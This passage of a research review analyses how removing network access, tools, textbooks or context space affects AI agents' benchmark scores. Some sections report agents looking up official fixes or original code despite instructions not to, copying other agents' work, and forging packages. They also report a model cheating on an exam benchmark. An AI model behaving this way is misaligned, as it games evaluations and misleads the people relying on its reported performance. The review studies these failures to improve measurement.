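At about the same time, Zheng, Shang and colleagues' *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) repaired the same benchmark by blocking code-hosting sites, hiding test files that could reveal the answer, and revising 102 tasks. According to Dan and colleagues, blocking these leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while 15 failures became passes, a net loss of 171 tasks. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks in the original benchmark, the drop was about 23 points, larger than either of Cursor's.

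Blocking a leak should rarely help an agent, so the 15 gains roughly indicate how many results change by chance. A similar number of losses may also be due to chance, which would leave about 170 losses caused by the block. These figures aren't enough to calculate the recovered share, which also depends on how many of the original passes were retrieved answers.

### How often agents look up answers

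How much an agent can lose when a benchmark is sealed depends on how many answers it was retrieving, which varies widely between models. Liu and Han searched the tool calls from their early, connected runs for signs that an agent had fetched the official repair. DeepSeek and Qwen models had done so in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), and in 310 of those they then edited a file. Claude models had fetched the repair in only 4 of 445 attempts.

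Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that retrieved the repair passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. This 25-point gap is not a reliable estimate of how much retrieval helped, because the agents decided when to look something up and the two groups may contain different tasks. If agents searched mostly when they were stuck, the gap understates the benefit of retrieval. If they searched mostly when the issue text clearly referred to the repair, and those issues were also better written and easier, the gap overstates it.

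The mix of models could also differ between the groups. In later offline runs on about 445 tasks, one DeepSeek model passed 81% to 84% and a small Qwen model passed 67% to 72%. If the stronger model retrieved more often, some of the 25 points would reflect its strength. Estimating the causal effect would require running the same models on the same tasks with and without the network. Liu and Han instead discarded the connected runs and enforced the offline rule at the network level rather than through the prompt.

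In the remaining experiments, every agent was offline, and changing the interface made little difference. Claude Opus 5 usually solved 35 or 36 of 45 tasks in Claude Code, and removing either the editing tools or the shell changed that by at most one task. However, 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

Claude models had a low retrieval rate in this study, but Opus 4.8 had a high one in Cursor's. The two studies used different harnesses and prompts, and probably different Claude models, so the rate does not seem to be a fixed trait of one company's models. Dan and colleagues also found a low rate for the newer Opus 5, which, with the network open, contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25.

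Telling agents not to look up a solution does not reliably stop them. In *ProgramBench*, agents receive a working program and its manual, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. When agents had internet access but were told not to look up the original code, a majority of judges still flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36% of tasks, Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on only 1%.

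Hiding a project's identity also does not reliably stop agents from finding the original solution. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can update a product's user documentation after its code changes. In an audit of an earlier version that masked the repository's identity, 31% of runs had found the original pull request. Another 6% had copied from other agents' earlier work on the same machine. The current version runs each agent in a fresh container that can reach only the model's provider. The team acknowledges that internet access can help documentation agents in ordinary use, but the audit does not measure how much the agents lost without it.

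These differences make a drop hard to interpret without a retrieval rate. If all of the drop comes from lost answers, then:

Drop = unrestricted score × share of successes retrieved × share not recovered

Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, but Jain doesn't report how often it had retrieved answers. If it had retrieved answers for 40% of the tasks it solved, it still solved 31% of those tasks without the network. If it had done so for 80%, it still solved 65% of them. Opus 4.6's tiny drop is also ambiguous, since the model may have seldom looked up answers or may have been able to solve those tasks without them.

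### A score of 99.4% with the network closed

The final version of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives agents no network access except to the model and grades each patch in a clean copy of the task's environment. Under these conditions, Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4%).

This is higher than Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro with internet access, but it does not show that removing access helped, because Opus 5 is a newer model and the tasks had changed. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. In some, the hidden tests required behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct patch could fail. For example, the tests for one task required the agent to remove `.app` from the end of a program's name, but the instructions did not mention this. No agent solved the task in the team's original runs, but all five systems they checked solved it after they added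 the requirement to the instructions.

A before-and-after comparison would require Opus 5's score on the same 642 tasks with internet access. Its score without access was within 0.6 points of 100%, so access could have raised it by at most that much. Weaker models had more room to gain, such as Haiku 5.5, which solved 87.2%.

The result is strong evidence that Opus 5 does not need to look up these repairs while it works. But the bugs and their repairs were public before the models were trained, so Opus 5 could still have remembered some of them.

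### Telling lost answers from lost documentation and packages

Cutting off internet access removes several things at once, including legitimate help that a developer might also use, such as a library's manual or a missing package. The experiments on public bugs removed different combinations of these things.

| Experiment | Repository history | Code-hosting sites | Other web pages | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
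| Cursor's sealed runs | All removed | Blocked | Blocked | Available |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | Later commits removed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* | – | Blocked | Blocked only if listed | Blocked only if listed |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Repair removed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

*Claw-SWE-Bench (2026)* provides the cleanest test of how much agents lose when they can no longer find the answers in a repository's history. It found that the repositories for non-Python tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual still contained commits made after the bug, including the repairs. It compared eight models on the benchmark's 300 tasks before and after removing those commits. A developer working at the time of the bug would not have had the later commits, so removing them took away the answers but left the agents' ordinary sources of help.

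None of the eight models scored higher after the change. Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Qwen's drop amounts to six tasks and could easily be chance. Opus 4.7 lost more here than in Cursor's sealed runs on the same benchmark, even though Cursor also blocked the web. Its drop in those runs ranged from 1.6 to 5.1 points, depending on the effort setting. The harness and prompt evidently influence how often a model exploits a leak, and chance may account for some of the difference.

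Cursor's design does not allow the same separation of causes. Packages remained available, so missing packages are unlikely to have caused the score drops. But Cursor removed the project's earlier history and manuals as well as the later commits and pull requests that could contain answers. For Opus 4.8, the high retrieval rate makes the loss of those answers the most plausible main cause, but it does not rule out the others.

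Transcripts can help separate these uses if the reviewer has a precise rule. *FrogNano (2026)* counts a network request as retrieval only if it goes to a code-hosting site that serves the fix for that particular task. Downloading a data file linked in the issue does not count, nor does reading an unrelated project's code to compare behavior. With such a rule, testers could block only the requests that reveal answers and see how much of the drop remains.

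Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 on 112 historical bugs, with and without instructions for building and testing each project. Such instructions help an agent but don't reveal the repair. Without them, the share of patches that stopped the known crash fell from 92% to 72% on the 25 bugs in C and C++ projects and from 84% to 80% on Rust bugs, but rose from 69% to 73% on Go bugs. Go and Rust projects mostly use the same few standard commands, so an agent can guess them, whereas C and C++ projects vary much more. The C and C++ result is plausible but rests on a difference of only five tasks.

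In a second experiment, the effect of withholding information depended on its form. When the researchers withheld a short program that triggered each Go bug, the success rate fell from 95% to 69%. For the C and C++ bugs, withholding the input file that caused the crash made no difference to the success rate. A Go program shows which function fails and how to call it, while a crash file is mostly unreadable. The C and C++ bug reports also already included a record of where the program crashed.

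With the network closed in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, some agents that could not download a package made a fake one instead. Gemini did this in three tasks by forging package records or editing the shared package store, and Opus 5 and a model called Inkling each forged a package version. All the forgeries passed in the agent's own environment, so grading only there would have counted them as successful workarounds. They failed in the clean copy because they were not part of the submitted patch.

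Tasks with no published answer offer another way to measure the value of documentation. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 72 video-game programming tasks, 23 taken from real projects and 49 based on games written for the benchmark. When agents had internet access, they copied code from the original public repositories, which could inflate scores on the 23 tasks from real projects. The other 49 have no original repository to copy, so a drop in scores without internet access would mainly reflect the loss of documentation and other help. Open research problems have the same advantage, since the web can supply background but no finished solution.

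## Removing tools, web access and source texts on research tasks

### Open problems with and without the web

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, the oldest of which, Goldbach's conjecture, dates from 1742. For each problem, the agent receives the question, the progress so far and a list of references, and can work for up to 12 hours with a computer.

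Because there is no answer key, language models grade the submissions. A grader decides whether the agent solved the problem. If it did not, the grader decides whether any partial result was trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough, meaning that it removed a central obstacle.

The web comparison used one agent model, Qwen3.8-Max, and one grader, GLM-5.3. The table counts nontrivial results and breakthroughs together as substantial partial results.

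| Harness | Web access | Solved | Substantial partial results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | 5 | 68 |
| Claude Code | No | 5 | 59 |
| OpenCode | No | 7 | 68 |

Without the web, Qwen solved as many problems as before and kept 87% of its substantial partial results. It solved three problems only with the web and three others only without it.

One would expect this pattern if the web helps with background but cannot provide an answer, though the evidence is thin. Switching from Claude Code to OpenCode with the network closed also produced 9 more partial results, so the web mattered no more than the choice of harness. The difference between 59 and 68 out of 82 has a p-value of about 0.09 if the two are treated as unrelated samples. With only five solutions in either condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on solved problems.

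The results also depend on the grader. GLM-5.3 accepted seven of the OpenCode solutions and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted two. Graders gave credit for any relevant result that went beyond the problem statement, so an agent with web access could have earned credit for a partial result someone else had already published.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proofs don't need a model to judge them. Mathematicians usually leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step, written in a programming language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks all the steps and either accepts or rejects the proof.

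A Lean proof may depend on definitions and intermediate results that Mathlib, Lean's shared library, does not yet contain. The author then has to write those as well as translate the argument line by line.

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) contains 341 tasks of this kind, built from 24 advanced textbooks and lecture notes. Human experts wrote each theorem in Lean and left one or more gaps where the proofs belong (230 tasks have only one). The agent receives the textbook passage that states the theorem and proves it in ordinary language, and it must fill every gap to solve the task.

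The tasks are long. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models tested, solved 281 of them. Its median solution had 300 lines of working code and 24 supporting definitions and results.

The agent has four main kinds of tool:

- File tools let it read, search and edit the files in its workspace.
- A scratchpad runs any piece of Lean code and returns the errors.
- A build command compiles the whole submission and returns the errors.
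- A search engine, Loogle, finds results in Mathlib.

The agent has no general shell or internet access and can spend up to $200 per task. When it finishes, the harness copies its proof into a clean workspace for checking, so changes it made elsewhere cannot help it pass.

### From many attempts to one

Arnal and colleagues first removed the entire agent loop. On the 230 tasks with one gap, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash received the same theorem, definitions and textbook passage, but had to write the whole proof in a single response. Sol solved 6 tasks this way, compared with 163 as an agent, and Gemini solved 3, compared with 148. Their success rates were 4% and 2% of what they had been as agents.

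The nine tasks that the models solved in one response were easy ones that all nine models in the study also solved as agents. For the other tasks, the experiment cannot separate the effects of losing library searches, error messages, revisions and most of the computing time, because the one-response limit removes them all at once.

### Removing the tools one at a time

To separate these causes, the researchers kept the loop and removed individual tools on a fixed set of 72 tasks. They ran the agents three times with all tools and once under each restriction.

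| Tools removed | GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks solved | Gemini 3.7 Flash, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| Scratchpad | 45 | 36 |
| Library search | 44 | 35 |
| Build command | 39 | 24 |
| Scratchpad and build command | 4 | 1 |
| Everything except file tools | 1 | 1 |

Each model had the same outcome in all three unrestricted runs on 69 of the 72 tasks. Outcomes on the other three varied by chance, so a difference of one or two tasks means little. Losing the scratchpad or the library search made no clear difference to either model. Gemini's loss of about 13 tasks without the build command is much too large to be chance, but it is less certain that Sol's loss of about 4 was a real effect.

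An agent can use a tool heavily without needing it. In a typical unrestricted run, Sol called the library search 62 times, more than any other tool the researchers removed. Without it, Sol read files more often, about 55 times per run instead of 7, and solved just as many tasks.

The agent could also use the scratchpad in place of the build command, or the reverse. When the build command was missing, Sol reproduced it through the scratchpad on 26 of the 72 tasks. Removing either tool alone was therefore an interface restriction, but removing both was an access restriction because the agent could no longer check whether Lean would accept its proof.

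This last condition is close to the test missing from the coding experiments. The agent could still read, search and edit files and use its library search, but it could not run anything. Sol kept 9% of its success rate and Gemini kept 3%.

The experiment also allows a rare estimate of the recovered share, because the condition with both tools removed approximates the score with no workaround. Using the average of the three unrestricted runs, the shares after losing the build command are:

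Sol: (39 − 4) ÷ (43.3 − 4) ≈ 89%

Gemini: (24 − 1) ÷ (37.3 − 1) ≈ 63%

Both shares are probably somewhat too high. An agent that could test short fragments of Lean, but not use the scratchpad to imitate the build command, might have solved more than 4 tasks in one case and more than 1 in the other. The workaround would then account for less of the restricted score.

An agent that fully recovers its success rate after losing a tool may still spend more. On the 34 tasks that Gemini solved both with all its tools and without the scratchpad, its median spending per task was about 84% higher without the scratchpad. Sol had no comparable increase.

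### Taking away the textbook

In another experiment, the researchers removed the textbook passage and every mention of it in the prompt, but kept all the tools. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash attempted all 341 tasks with and without the passage.

| Outcome | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the textbook | 204 | 136 |
| Solved without it | 200 | 133 |
| Solved only with the textbook | 6 | 10 |
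| Solved only without it | 2 | 7 |

Both models kept 98% of their success rate. Neither difference is significant (exact McNemar test, p ≈ 0.29 for Opus 5 and p ≈ 0.63 for Gemini). The result is more precise than those of the coding experiments because few tasks changed outcome. For both models, the 95% range excludes a loss of much more than 3 percentage points.

The textbook comparison probably used lower reasoning effort than the main results. Arnal and colleagues say they used the same settings with and without the book, but the totals of 204 and 136 match the scores they report elsewhere for these models at lower effort. Their main results, at higher effort, were 211 and 179. Gemini in particular might respond differently to the book when it reasons for longer.

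Both agents consulted the textbook on more than 93% of the tasks when they had it, and it changed how they approached some of the proofs. One example is Rouché's theorem, which compares the number of zeros of two functions of a complex variable. Opus 5 finished the proof by following the textbook's sequence of steps. When it didn't have the book, it developed a method for counting zeros but stopped before the final step.

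On another task, about approximating a matrix by a simpler one, Opus 5 did worse with the textbook. It followed an argument that dropped a necessary condition, but without the book it chose a different argument and succeeded. A proof that is convenient for human readers can be harder to write in Lean than another proof of the same result.

### Why feedback can matter more than reference text

Arnal and colleagues attribute the textbook's small effect to the mathematics the models already know. The study's sources are openly available online, so the models may have seen the same proofs in training. But a model cannot have seen the error message for a proof it has just written. If it can't run Lean, it has to predict what the checker would report, and a wrong prediction leaves the error in the proof.

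Length makes this much harder. If each of *n* lines has an independent chance *p* of being correct, then:

Chance of a flawless proof = *pⁿ*

If each line of a 300-line proof has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole proof has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰). With feedback, the agent can find and repair the faulty lines, so it can try again after a mistake without losing the whole proof. The calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that errors are independent and real ones are not, but it shows why a model that understands an argument well can still fail to write it down without errors on the first attempt.

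It also suggests that the loss could shrink as models become more accurate. At 99.9% accuracy per line, the chance of a flawless proof rises to about 74%. Nobody has tested this on AutoformBench's strongest model, since the experiments with missing tools covered only Sol and Gemini.

Feedback helps only if the agent keeps using it. When an agent reported failure before spending a tenth of its budget, the harness normally rejected the report and prompted the agent to continue. In the main results, Gemini solved 41 of its 179 tasks after such a rejection, and several models solved many tasks only after filling their first context window.

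However, models sometimes do need reference text. In the 2024 cyber experiment, GPT-4 rarely succeeded without a description of the flaw, because it had no other way to know where to look. The loss depends on whether the model already has the missing information or can get it another way. That was possible for a well-known proof, but not for Lean's response to the model's own code.

### Exam questions and the choice of harness

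Tools add less when a model can already answer most questions by reasoning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AlphaDiana* using GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and AIME 26, which has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. They removed the tool descriptions and tool instructions from two harnesses, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, and tested each with the models Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2.6.

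Each harness had four comparisons. After the tools were removed, average accuracy fell in three of the four in ZeroClaw but rose in three of the four in OpenCode. Each harness kept its own control loop, so the effect of losing tools depended on both the model and the software around it.

Tool definitions may distract the model, but this explanation does not easily fit the difference between the harnesses. ZeroClaw has the longer list, including tools for scheduling, weather and drawing that have no obvious use in an exam, so it should have gained more from the removal if surplus definitions were the main problem. But it also lost a calculator, which might have offset such a gain. Zhou and colleagues changed the prompts along with the tools, so their results cannot separate these effects.

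Kimi's results in OpenCode show how the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Kimi attempted each of the 30 AIME problems four times.

| Measure | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts out of 120 | 104 | 116 |
| Average success rate | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Problems solved at least once | 30 | 29 |

Without tools, Kimi solved 29 problems on all four attempts and failed the remaining one every time. With tools, it solved every problem at least once but failed some of them on other attempts. Kimi without tools would therefore be the better choice for someone limited to one attempt, but tools would give a slight advantage to someone who can make four attempts and recognise a correct answer.

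The evidence that the tools were necessary comes from a single problem. An agent without the tools that had a 25% chance of solving it on each attempt would fail four times in a row about a third of the time, so the tools may not have been necessary.

The 12 extra correct attempts are stronger evidence, though not as strong as they appear, because attempts at the same problem are related. The totals imply that Kimi did better without tools on between 5 and 16 problems and worse on one. A test that counts problems rather than attempts gives p = 0.22 if Kimi did better on 5 problems and p < 0.001 if it did better on 16.

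A wider comparison shows that a harness can help on some questions and still lower the overall score. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen answered 159 of the 198 questions correctly when it responded once without a harness. With each of three harnesses, it correctly answered 8 to 13 questions that it had missed alone, but missed 18 to 36 that it had answered correctly. Some of these changes would also occur between two runs of the same system, but the net losses are consistent with the tool-use tax that Zhang and colleagues measured.

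### Problems solved with tools and problems that need them

A record of tool calls does not show whether the tools were necessary. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a photograph. The agent wrote a short program that displayed the photograph again, without cropping or enlarging it, and then answered. A model without tools answered correctly straight away.

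Guo and colleagues tested two open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to manipulate images and do calculations. The tasks involved photographs, printed text, charts and mathematics. They compared each agent with the same agent told not to write code, a form of soft enforcement, and with a separate model trained on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's but without examples of tool use.

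Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, it also solved 93.2% in at least one of the two settings without them. For Thyme, the share was 96.0%.

These shares differ from retained shares in two ways. A problem counted if either alternative solved it, which gave the settings without tools two chances, one of them with a different model. The comparison also leaves out problems that only the alternatives solved. Some of the remaining 4% to 7% may be due to chance, since a second run with tools would not solve exactly the same problems either.

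Results are more mixed when the same agent is tested with and without tools. Without them, DeepEyesV2's score fell from 41.5% to 33.1% on TreeBench, which tests the understanding of photographs, and from 88.1% to 83.3% on ChartQA, which tests chart reading. Its score on the mathematics test WeMath rose from 37.8% to 43.1%. An average over many benchmarks would hide both the losses and the gains.

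Guo and colleagues also looked at only the cases in which an agent had called a tool, and found that the agents gained about as many correct answers as they lost. In 9.3% of these cases, DeepEyesV2 was right when it used the tool but wrong when it was told not to write code, and in 9.4% the reverse was true. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%.

These results apply to two fairly small agents that often used tools when they didn't need them. An agent that called its tools more selectively might keep the corrections and avoid some of the errors, so losing the tools would lower its score more.

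### When the tool does what the model cannot

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessBench*, found a much larger loss on wireless engineering problems. Their agent ran on Qwen-Turbo and had a Python tool, a unit converter and a formula checker. On a set of homework problems, it scored 81.8% with these tools and 62.4% without them, a drop of 19.3 points that left it with 76% of its original score.

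The type of problem helps explain the difference from the image study. Many of these problems require several steps of arithmetic with logarithms and unusual functions, and the answer must be in the right unit. Confusing dBW and dBm, two common units of power, makes the result wrong by a factor of 1,000. When GPT-4o attempted the benchmark without tools, 23% of its mistakes were unit and magnitude errors and another 18% were arithmetic errors. A short Python program can prevent many of these mistakes, whereas using a program to redisplay a photograph adds no information.

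The study's design may exaggerate the loss. Tong and colleagues built both the agent and the benchmark, and they warn that this may partly explain the agent's high score. They also measured the drop on the same problems they had used to tune the agent's workflow, in which the model solves a problem and then writes a program to recalculate the answer. An agent designed to work without tools might have checked its arithmetic another way.

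Two other parts of the benchmark truly restrict access. The agent has to allocate network capacity to a user based on the signal quality at the user's location. That figure comes from a simulation of radio waves on a university campus, and the agent can look it up only with a tool. Models without the tool had to guess, and they got this item right less than 5% of the time. Better reasoning would hardly help, because the problem statement does not contain the information needed to work it out.

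### Humanity's Last Exam and the trend over time

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. It seems well suited to testing whether newer models depend less on tools, because developers often publish scores both with and without them. According to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web page summarising Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with web search and code execution and kept 88% of that score without tools, at 56.8%.

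Finding the exam's answers online probably explains little of that gap. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, and a second model reviewed the transcripts so that answers taken from such sources could be marked wrong. With better detection, Anthropic (2026) found three more cases of cheating by Claude Opus 4.6, but this lowered the model's earlier score with tools only from 53.1% to 53.0%.

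Tools do not help every model on these questions. Zhou and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B-IT on 587 questions from a version of the exam with verifiable answers. It answered 164 correctly on its own and 140 in OpenCode. It wrote almost the same amount of text in both cases, so it wrote 16.5% more text per correct answer in OpenCode.

The published scores do not show whether the gap narrows as models improve, because the models were tested under different settings. Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question with tools. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists another result with the same tools and grading model, but a limit of 1 million. A higher limit lets an agent search and calculate for longer, which could widen the gap even if the newer model depended on its tools no more than the older one.

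## Shrinking the context an agent can keep

An agent's history grows with every file it opens and every test it runs, so on a long task the history can outgrow the context window unless the harness removes something. Fan and colleagues cut off every tool result at 24,000 characters, roughly 6,000 tokens. Their agents could take up to 300 steps, but five results at that limit would nearly fill a 32,000-token window.

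A smaller window does more harm when the agent can't get the lost text back. The agent can reopen a file that has dropped out of its history, so that loss works like an interface restriction. If it loses a conclusion it never wrote down, it has to work out the answer again.

### Dropping, storing and summarising old text

Suppose an agent opened a long login file at step 3, and by step 60 its context window is almost full. The harness in Fan and colleagues' experiments can make room in three ways.

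An agent can drop old output, such as the contents of a file it opened, by replacing it with a short placeholder. The model still receives the record of opening the file, but not its text. This takes no extra call to the model, though the agent must open the file again if it needs a detail.

The harness can also save the full output outside the context before dropping it, put an identifier in the placeholder, and offer a recall tool that returns the saved text. This is most useful when the agent can't easily reproduce the output, for example because the file has changed or the command took a long time to run.

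The third method is summarising. The harness separately calls the same model, without tools, and asks it to condense the oldest messages into a running summary that replaces them. A summary can preserve a conclusion, such as which line lets an empty password through, in very few tokens. But the call costs money, and the agent loses any detail the summary leaves out.

Fan and colleagues' combined policy uses all three methods in stages. It always keeps the instructions, the task and the most recent part of the history word for word. In a window with 100,000 usable tokens, the recent part takes up about 30,000 and always includes at least the last two turns. When the history reaches 60,000 tokens, the harness stores and drops long tool results from the middle. If the history still reaches 85,000 tokens, it summarises the oldest of the remaining messages.

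### Four windows and five policies

The researchers compared this combined policy with four others: no management, dropping alone, dropping with recall, and summarising alone. Without management, a run ended with an error when its history exceeded the window. They tested every policy with windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. They used the same four models and two benchmarks as in their bash-only experiment, but gave the agents all their tools. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified for the largest and smallest windows.

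| Model | No management, 128k | No management, 32k | Drop, points | All three methods, 128k | All three methods, 32k | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | 24.8% | 9.4% | 15.4 | 25.2% | 21.2% | 4.0 |
| Nemotron 120B | 40.2% | 11.4% | 28.8 | 44.0% | 42.2% | 1.8 |
| Nemotron 550B | 59.8% | 6.4% | 53.4 | 65.8% | 55.6% | 10.2 |
| Mistral | 67.4% | 12.6% | 54.8 | 68.6% | 63.8% | 4.8 |

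The 550B model lost more points than the 30B model both with and without management. Without management, it kept 11% of its success rate, compared with 38% for the 30B model, and ended up with the lower score. In the bash-only experiment, by contrast, the smallest Nemotron model lost the most and the largest lost nothing.

With all three methods, the 30B and 550B models each kept 84% of their success rate, so the stronger model lost more points because it started with a higher score. The 120B model and Mistral kept 96% and 93%, so the loss no longer followed the strength of the model.

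With all three context-management methods in use, most of the 550B model's loss came from the last cut in window size, from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens. That cut lowered the model's score by 2.4 points with all three methods and by 30.4 points with none.

The experiment also makes it possible to calculate a recovered share, because the unmanaged run at 32,000 tokens provides the score with no workaround. Taking the managed score at 128,000 tokens as the full score gives:

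550B: (55.6 − 6.4) ÷ (65.8 − 6.4) ≈ 83%

30B: (21.2 − 9.4) ÷ (25.2 − 9.4) ≈ 75%

These shares mainly measure how well the harness compensated for the smaller context. The harness controlled when to drop or summarise text, although the model wrote the summaries and had to continue from what was left.

On Terminal-Bench, the results with all three methods were less consistent. When the window shrank from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens, the 550B model solved 11 fewer of the 89 tasks and the 120B model solved 6 fewer, but the 30B model solved 4 more and Mistral 5 more. Fan and colleagues ran each task once per setting, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

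### Runs that ended when the window overflowed

Nearly all of the unmanaged loss on SWE-bench came from runs that overflowed. Averaged over the four models, 8.7% of runs overflowed with the largest window and 78.7% with the smallest, while the success rate fell from 48.1% to 10.0%. If every run that overflowed counted as a failure, then:

Success rate = share of runs that fit × success rate of those runs

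With the largest context window, 91.3% of runs fit, and about 53% of those succeeded. With the smallest, 21.3% fit, and about 47% of those succeeded. If the success rate among runs that fit had not dropped, the overall success rate would still have fallen to 11.2%. By this calculation, runs that no longer fit account for about 37 of the 38 percentage points lost.

The calculation may overstate how much of the loss overflow caused, because the runs that fit in a small window were probably on easier tasks and should have succeeded more often. A second estimate uses the four managed policies, under which no run overflowed. Their average success rate fell by only 5.2 points, from 50.8% to 45.6%, so preventing overflow removed about 86% of the loss. The remaining 14% includes any harm done by dropping or summarising text that the agent needed.

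Overflow also explains why the stronger model lost more, since it normally works longer on each task. With the largest window, the 550B model's median run lasted 70 to 74 turns, depending on the policy, compared with 39 to 42 for the 30B model. With the smallest window and no context management, the median run ended after 20 to 30 turns, usually while the agent was still looking for the faulty code.

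On Terminal-Bench, the overflow rate rose from 12.1% to 61.0%, but the average success rate fell by only 7.9 points. Many of the runs that overflowed would probably have failed anyway.

A smaller window can lower the cost of each solved task. With all three methods, the 550B model cost $2.33 per SWE-bench task at 128,000 tokens and $1.45 at 32,000, or about $3.54 and $2.61 per solved task. Dropping output without summarising saved nothing, at $2.57 per task in the small window. The unmanaged agent cost only $0.26 per task, but it solved so few that each solved task cost about $4.06.

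### Why agents seldom recalled old output

The recall tool made almost no difference. Across the 32 combinations of model, benchmark and window, dropping with recall beat dropping alone in 15, did worse in 14 and tied in 3. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered the tool, no agent called it. Agents averaged 0.54 calls per task with the smallest window and 0.007 with the largest, where the harness needed to drop less. The 30B model made most of the calls. On Terminal-Bench, where it used recall most, it averaged 4.3 calls per task and solved three fewer tasks than without the tool.

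Fan and colleagues show that agents rarely used recall but do not test why. A likely reason is that a coding agent's files are still on disk. It can reopen a file or repeat a search and get current results, whereas the stored copy may predate its own edits. The agent may also not know what it is missing, since a placeholder contains little information about the text it replaced.

Recall should matter more when the agent cannot reproduce the original. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, prove a limit for that case. Suppose a history contains *N* unrelated blocks of information, each *k* bits long, and the prompt has room for *B* bits. The agent has to reduce the history before it learns which block it will need. Without recall, its chance of reproducing that block exactly is at most:

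*B* ÷ (*N* × *k*) + 1 ÷ *k*

An agent without recall that has room for 20,000 bits has at most a 20.1% chance of succeeding when there are 100 blocks of 1,000 bits. With recall, it can always succeed if the instructions, a list of the stored blocks and one recovered block all fit in the prompt.

The proof describes a task that requires an exact detail from an unpredictable part of the history, with no other copy available. Repairing a repository rarely meets all three conditions. Real histories are less demanding because much of a tool's output is repetitive, the agent often knows which parts will matter, and it can repeat many of its calls.

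### Agents that manage their own context

Xu and colleagues also built VISTA, a system that lets the agent decide what to move out of its context window. They argue that models are bad at this mainly because they don't get the facts they need. When they asked four models to estimate the size of their own histories, the median errors ranged from 43% to 84%.

VISTA divides the history into numbered blocks and adds a status display that lists each block's size, age and type, and the space remaining. The agent can archive a block by replacing it with a short summary. The harness saves the exact text to a file, which the agent can later read or search with its ordinary tools. If the context exceeds the limit, the harness disables all task tools until the agent has made room.

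The main test was LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 workflow tasks, such as sorting an email inbox, with histories that can run to millions of tokens. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash with a 128,000-token limit, then removed parts of the system one at a time. They also tested some of these versions on BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent answers research questions by searching a collection of documents.

| Version | LOCA-Bench tasks solved | BrowseComp-Plus success rate |
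|---|---|---|
| Complete | 38 | 58.0% |
| Without the archive | 27 | – |
| Without the status display | 28 | 50.0% |
| Without recovery of archived text | 34 | 43.3% |
| Ordinary agent loop | 17 | 39.3% |

On LOCA-Bench, the agent kept 71% of its successes without the archive and 74% without the status display. Neither result is conclusive by itself, since treating the totals as unrelated samples gives p ≈ 0.07 for the archive and p ≈ 0.10 for the display, though a paired test might be clearer. The complete system succeeded on 38 tasks and the ordinary loop on 17, a difference much too large to be chance.

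Without the status display, the agent still had its archive but used it badly. It archived blocks 255 times over the 75 tasks and recovered text only 57 times. With the display, it archived 69 times and recovered 105 times. It also used 5.25 million tokens per task without the display, versus 2.86 million for the complete system.

A simple example shows why agents archive so much when they can't see block sizes. Suppose an agent has 50 blocks, one of which is large and no longer needed. Archiving that block would free enough space, while each of the others will be needed later and would free only a fifth as much. An agent that can read the sizes archives only the large block. One that chooses at random archives an average of 4.7 needed blocks before it has enough room. Real agents do better than random because they can roughly judge size from the text, but the error rates above suggest that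 they don't judge it well.

Without recovery, the agent completed only 4 fewer tasks on LOCA-Bench, a difference that could be chance. On BrowseComp-Plus, removing recovery lowered the success rate by 14.7 points over 150 questions (p ≈ 0.01 if the samples are treated as unrelated). The window held only about 12,000 tokens, and the agent typically had to go through about 17,000 before it first found the key document. Evidence often had to leave the window before the agent was ready to answer, so an exact copy was more valuable than in Fan and colleagues' coding tasks.

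The amount of material matters as much as the size of the window. On LOCA-Bench tasks with about 8,000 tokens of context, VISTA scored 86.7% and the ordinary agent scored 84.0%. At 128,000 tokens, they scored 50.7% and 22.7%. On BrowseComp-Plus, VISTA's advantage was also small when the window was very large, because the ordinary agent kept most of its evidence anyway. In tiny windows, the status display took up scarce space.

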